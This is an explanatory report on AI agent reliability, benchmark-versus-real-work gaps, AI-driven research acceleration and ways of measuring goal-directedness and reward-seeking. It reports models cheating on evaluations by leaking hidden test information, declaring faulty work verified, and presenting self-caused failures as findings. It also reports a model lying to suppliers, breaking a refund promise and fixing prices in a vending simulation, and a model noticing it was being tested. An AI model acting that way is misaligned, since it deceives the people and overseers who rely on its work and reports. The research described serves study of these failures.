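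To find out whether steps get harder as a task goes on, researchers have to measure performance at individual steps. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the total is 12 after the first word and −28 after the second.

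All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in the main experiment, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

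Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong. They considered whether the growing text was confusing the model or its own earlier mistakes were influencing it.

They separated these by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals, and larger models were no less susceptible. They suggest this happens because pretraining teaches a model to write what is likely to come next, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake is likely. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent,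 but in this experiment each error made further errors more likely.

Wrong totals in the record did not lower the accuracy of reasoning models, perhaps because these models worked out each step afresh instead of continuing the pattern. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues think execution errors also explain why models failed on Apple's larger puzzles, where they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. The miscounting in *SokoBench* was a similar failure.

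But reasoning doesn't make a step equally easy in every task. Zhao asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to compute chains of small calculations of the form

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were identical. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b attempted chains of 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version.

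Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. Asking Qwen3-8B for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, brought its error rate back down to that of a short task. This supports dividing long work among fresh contexts, as some harnesses do, but only if something checks each part's result before the next part uses it. Both models are small and neither used tools, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the best agents.

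### Mistakes that give no sign

An agent can correct a mistake only if it notices it. METR's revised paper compared failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a newer model and found that the newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 often repeated actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information they had not been given.

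Li and colleagues found a similar split in command-line tests. Models usually handled explicit errors well, but Kimi K3 often declared faulty work verified. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, half of its mistakes produce an error message, and it repairs 90% of those, a 100-step run succeeds 58% of the time. If every mistake produced a message, the run would succeed 90% of the time. Repairing all the mistakes that produce a message would raise the 58% only to about 61%, because the silent mistakes would remain.

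Long trajectories produce silent mistakes in several ways. A model can lose track of the current state, as Lee's 27-billion-parameter model did on long series of rearrangements. It can also lose an instruction when the harness condenses the history into a summary. If a user says at the start that a program must keep working with old files, and the summary omits this, nothing in the model's context shows that anything is missing. A model can also stop too soon, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do when its context filled up.

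Some apparent successes on long tasks come from cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent had a scored success rate of 50% on those tasks, counting the illegitimate runs as failures would lower it to at most 42%.

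### Succeeding every time

To measure consistency, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

As k grows, pass^k never rises and pass@k never falls. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same average success rate. The mixed agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest.

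| Agent | Average success | All 8 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds on the same half of tasks every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

METR found a pattern like the mixed agent's when GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its 50% horizon. Which column matters depends on how the agent is used. A programmer who can test eight proposed repairs needs only one that works, but a shop whose agent handles the same kind of refund for eight customers needs all eight to be right.

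Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 70 ways to pick four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by average success to measure consistency. For k = 8, this ratio is 1 for the first agent in the table, about 0.67 for the mixed one and 0.008 for the last.

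τ-bench itself simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, while the agent has to follow company rules and use tools to look up or change records. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and address changes, and 15 tools, seven of which change records, according to *CAST* (2026). A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. In 2024, GPT-4o and similar models succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

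In an October 2026 analysis cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría used METR's repeated runs to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

If the hazard were constant, as Ord's half-life assumes, four runs of a one-hour task would contain as many chances to fail as one four-hour task of the same kind. The four-run horizon would then be exactly a quarter of the single-run horizon, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The real gap is smaller, so agents do better on four one-hour runs than on one four-hour task. Either the hazard rises as an agent works, or longer tasks are harder from the first minute, as in Zhao's experiment with chains of calculations. Zhao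 proves that final results alone generally can't distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, benchmarks would also have to record whether each run was still on track at fixed checkpoints.

There is moderate evidence that the hazard isn't constant. In Zhao's own analysis, the pattern held for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer data, but for none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Runs launched together may also share a technical fault, which would make them agree more often than they should and shrink the gap.

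### Does reliability improve along with ability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, draws on fields such as nuclear safety to argue that repeated success is only part of reliability. A reliable system is consistent (it behaves the same way under identical conditions), robust (its performance declines gradually as conditions worsen) and predictable (it can recognise when it is likely to fail). A coding assistant could repair the same program ten times out of ten and still fail when a software package is missing, or report success when it has not found the fault.

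Rabanser and colleagues hold that greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater reliability. METR's horizons partly support this. In the revised paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the ratio between them stayed roughly the same. But newer agents are more reliable on tasks of any given length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's revised tasks. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. In nine months, the best systems' success rate on tasks of about three hours rose from 50% to 80%.

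That is progress in consistency, but neither horizon measures robustness or predictability. Predictability matters because an agent that fails one task in five is much more useful if it can flag which one for its user.

### Are people more consistent?

METR's data on people show a different pattern. In the original study, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours. But Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate gives 0.4%, so people depart from the half-life model far more than the essay suggests.

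The Weibull estimate of k is about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for AI agents. Given the same 50% horizon, these curves imply the following success rates:

| | Tasks an eighth as long | Tasks at the 50% horizon | Tasks eight times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

On these figures, people are less reliable than agents on short tasks and more reliable on long ones. People may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, but there are other possible explanations. The human curve combines people of different ability, and the strongest of them may account for most of the successes on long tasks. Some people also failed because they gave up, not because they got the answer wrong. Pass^8 has no good human equivalent either, because someone who has solved a problem once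 will remember the solution on the next attempt.

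## Does success on tests carry over to real work?

Test designers have to choose a clear goal and a way to score the result, and they usually supply the necessary files and software. At work, someone often has to find out what the client wants, locate the right files and judge when the result is good enough. A system might therefore do well on tests partly because the designers have already done the parts of the job it would do worst.

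Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between test results and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that benchmark scores predict with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The true ratios could be quite different, because the predictions come from converting scores on a general index of ability into METR's time horizons, and 80% horizons are themselves uncertain.

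### Software that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems from real open-source projects. A program scores each proposed fix by running tests. In a real project, a change also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code.

In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this strictness, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

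Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem. In the averaging example, an assistant could pass the test by making the function return zero whenever anything goes wrong. The function would also return zero for a list that contained a word by mistake, and nobody would see an error.

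Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that people often write them to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This seems to matter less here, since METR checked 27 problems and found only one where maintainers would have accepted an AI change that failed the tests.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors would normally revise their code after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

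Newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition built it because existing benchmarks rewarded code that passed tests but "wouldn't survive a real codebase", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Experienced maintainers wrote its criteria. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 29.3% there and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The hardest part of FrontierCode probably has harder problems as well as stricter standards, so the standards alone don't explain the 66-point difference between Fable 5's two scores.

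### Do developers work faster?

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved greatly since then. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

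Staff estimates are even higher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models. But in a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

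Such a multiple is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI help is worth as much as four hours of work for every hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. It calls a gain that large very unlikely for the models of the time. Developers are very probably faster than in 2025, but these figures don't show by how much.

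### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

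A model can meet 65% of the criteria without doing 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

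Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same problem in June, in a test of 91 office tasks with thousands of disorganised input files. Claude Fable 5 scored highest overall but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria will meet all ten about 1% of the time. A client might still accept work that misses a minor criterion, so the 3% figure probably understates how much of the work is usable.

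Epoch's average also leaves out basic charts. Epoch dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates the task. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay low while models take over more of the work.

The Remote Labor Index covers 240 real freelance projects, including jewellery design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. At the benchmark's launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The standard is high because each project has its own specialist, and hardly anyone could match all of them.

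Some of the improvement may come from a better harness. The newer models had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent also criticised each draft, because the working agents tended to overrate their own results.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges are still bad at operating the software needed to do so. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, however, so it may be good enough for tracking relative progress.

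### Running a business for months

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, simulates running a vending machine business, where success is easy to measure but depends on months of decisions as customers and suppliers respond. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, and chooses the stock and prices. In the original version (Backlund and Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended with $476. Runs could collapse after a small misunderstanding, such as the model believing that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

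In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model handled stock, prices and customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, according to *Project Vend* (2025). The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

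By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could make about $8,000 in a simulated year on a revised Vending-Bench. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. According to *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, lied to suppliers, and arranged to fix prices with competitors. The money from this counted towards its score, but a real owner could have been sued for the same conduct.

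Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. If so, the invented account is weak evidence of how these models would run a shop. Opus 4.6 broke its promise deliberately, to save money, so the finding is no reason to discount that case.

### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Work stopped after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in total. Sherburn compared the models' results with the best expert attempt on each task. There were 24 recruited experts, and at least two attempted each task.

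Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this expert baseline, meaning it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 23 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency, compared with every 14 months before that. Their performance measured by final scores has not accelerated and doubles every 14.6 months. The difference may be because scores rise very slowly late in a run, so a slightly better score can correspond to many hours of computing, much as a small gain in success rate can produce a large jump in METR's time horizon. The three-month figure may therefore exaggerate how quickly judgement is improving.

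*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which TasteVal does not test. It had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

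### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The best way to find out whether AI helps with research is to see whether a laboratory that uses it makes faster progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to investigate this. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

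The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 grew at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

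Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

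Cotra, who did not see the redacted material, estimated how much AI must be helping the researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute, so doubling the overall rate might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Suppose that this improvement depends equally on researchers' labour L and the compute C available for experiments:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C).

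If C is unchanged, making the rate k times as fast takes k² times as much labour, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. That is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

Even if the estimate is right, it describes people and AI working together, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the coding. Progress is also measured on an index of benchmarks, so doubling the rate of improvement on that index does not necessarily mean that the models become useful for real work twice as fast.

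### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can make a solution "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

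People had supplied the question, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its official statement specifies what counts as a solution, including the version with an outside force. OpenAI also built the system of agents, and a program checked the proof.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and OpenAI disagree about where the method came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI began using it after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct either way, but if the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the agents' contribution was to carry out a very difficult plan. Otherwise, the agents may have found the plan as well.

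In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup without outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They relied heavily on AI, and their proof has a version that a computer can check.

### What was left for the system to decide

| Work | Supplied by people or other software | Left to the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
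| Code changes reviewed by METR | The problem report, the project's files and the tests | Where the fault lay, how to fix it and when to submit |
| Epoch's office tasks | The assignment, examples of earlier work and the standard | How to do the work and what to report |
| Freelance projects | The client's brief, input files, applications and a critic | The design, the choice of applications and the revisions |
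| Vending-Bench | The aim of making money, the rules and the tools | Stock, prices, suppliers and treatment of customers |
| TasteVal | The problem, the score, the budget and a coding agent | Which experiments to run and what to conclude |
| Research at Anthropic | Direction and review by engineers | Much of the coding, and perhaps more that the redactions hide |
| Navier–Stokes | The problem, the system of agents, the proof checker and possibly the method | The details of the proof and possibly the method |

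The systems made many important decisions, but people chose the overall task in every case. A good employee sometimes tells the client that the brief is wrong, but a score for completing the brief doesn't measure that.

### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

The most impressive result here is a proof, which a computer can check completely. Models also do well on software tests, which are fast but incomplete checks. Models do much worse when people judge their illustrations or research plans.

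There are good reasons to expect this. Automatic checks make training easier, and they also help while an agent is working. Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Ten thousand attempts will produce about ten successes, which is very useful if a program can pick them out, but nearly useless if a person has to look through ten thousand logos to find ten good ones.

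TasteVal is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation. Nobody can score the choice of an experiment when a model makes it, yet Opus 5.5 chose more efficiently than the experts. But each TasteVal task still ends in a score, so models may need only a measurable outcome, not a check on every decision. TASTE relies on researchers' opinions instead of a measurable outcome, and Fable 5 did badly on it. METR's staff also judged that none of the evaluations models designed in November were useful.

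The TasteVal and TASTE results aren't directly comparable, though. Opus 5.5 is a newer model than Fable 5, and choosing the next experiment is a different skill from comparing finished proposals. TASTE also measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

Freelance work fits the explanation less well. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music among the jobs that agents still can't do, although anyone who reads music can check a transcription against the recording. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes, although its quality is a matter of taste. Hearing, vision and skill with graphical software evidently matter too. Success does not fall as the projects get longer, so length doesn't explain the pattern either.

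Performance on work that is hard to check is also improving quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Todd argues that ease of checking is a matter of degree, that existing training methods still work when checks are slow but take longer, and that some of what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

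If Todd is right, hard-to-check work should lag behind mathematics and coding but still be within reach, and these results fit that prediction. The length of the lag is unclear, partly because human grading is slow and expensive. The 15.8% result on the Remote Labor Index is for Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

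## Do these systems pursue goals, or imitate agents that do?

When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business, it lied to suppliers and withheld a refund it had promised. Andon Labs had told it to maximise its bank balance, so it could have been pursuing money, or it could have been writing what an unscrupulous shopkeeper would do next. Both explanations fit that run, and they predict different behaviour only if circumstances change. If honesty became more profitable than lying, for example, a system that pursues money should become honest, while one that imitates a crook might carry on lying.

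Researchers study this difference by measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a given goal explains a system's behaviour.

### Did the model do its best?

Counting how much of a goal a system achieves mixes up trying and being able. A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

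GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the best average that a system with the same abilities could reach. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a typical error of about 10%. To find R*, the researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

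With five blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the tallest pair is 17.5. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but the towers it builds average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1, and most of the others clearly fell short on some tasks. They often took too few measurements, and every model took fewer per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

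The extra length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and in mostly the same order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. The score therefore seems to reflect a fairly stable trait of each model, at least in block-stacking tasks.

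It is less clear what that something is. Developers train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model that had learned this would skip measurements to finish sooner. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Users can also now choose how much effort a model makes, so persistence is partly a product setting. The eight models are all old, and the researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

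### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Matt MacDermott and colleagues, including Everitt, had taken a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measured how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal. For a single choice among n actions, the measure comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π(a) − log₂(1/n)], with π(a) ∝ exp(β U(a)).

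U(a) measures how well action a serves the goal. π(a) is the chance that an imaginary agent with that goal would choose a. The imaginary agent acts at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best action when β is large. E is the average over the real system's choices. The observer uses the β that best predicts those choices, then subtracts the score for blind guessing.

Suppose a robot mouse can turn left or right at a junction, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. One that turns towards it 90% of the time scores

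0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits,

and one that turns at random scores 0.

A mouse that always turns right would also score 1 bit if the cheese were always on the right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on each side equally often, this mouse scores 0 for seeking cheese, but still 1 for seeking the right-hand side. So the result depends on how varied the test situations are and which goals the observer considers. The observer also has to rule out contrived goals such as "do whatever this system does", because any perfectly consistent system would get the maximum score for that.

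Everitt and colleagues criticise this measure, among others, for ignoring differences in ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that doesn't much like cheese could both turn the right way 90% of the time.

### Looking for a map and a plan inside the model

An agent with a wrong map can fail to reach its goal even if every step makes sense given what it believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times each. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

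The model made fewer good moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference. This rules out fixed habits such as always turning right.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were steps towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A pure goal-seeker would ignore a useless key, so this looks like a small amount of imitation in a system that otherwise pursues its goal.

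The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict particular information from a model's internal activity. Each probe received the activity from just before the model started reasoning, plus the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was in that square. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The best probe got about 70% to 75% of squares right. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

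The researchers could then check whether the model's moves made sense on this decoded map:

| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes on the real grid that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
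| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the last column that many mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. At every size, the moves fit the real grid at least as well as they fit the decoded map, so the probe probably recovers only part of the model's information about the grid. Some mistakes would also look sensible on a wrong map by chance, because two of the four directions on an open grid usually lead towards the goal. Repeating the calculation with randomly distorted maps would help show how often this happens.

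Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from just before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from just after. Activity from before the reasoning worked better for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is an easy baseline to beat because a walker often takes several steps in the same direction. The model seems to start with a vague route and then concentrate on the next step.

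The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This worked only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it writes its move. Replacing all the activity where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's behaviour is directed at the goal in its prompt, but weak evidence that the decoded map or plan guides that behaviour.

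### A goal that nobody put in the prompt

In those experiments, the prompt supplied the goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal that a model might have picked up from reinforcement learning. In this training, a program called the grader scores the model's output, and the model is rewarded for high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching what the model does.

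The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model believes. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained the model to predict the text. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and users like, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

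Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

where p is how often the model uses comprehensions if it believes the grader prefers them, and q is how often it uses them if it believes the users do. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader.

Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The beliefs also had to conflict, because in early experiments a model that learned one party's preference tended to conclude that the others shared it.

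To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of tasks. For the version trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training of that version, which had learned its preference least well, but the method might also be slightly biased towards the grader.

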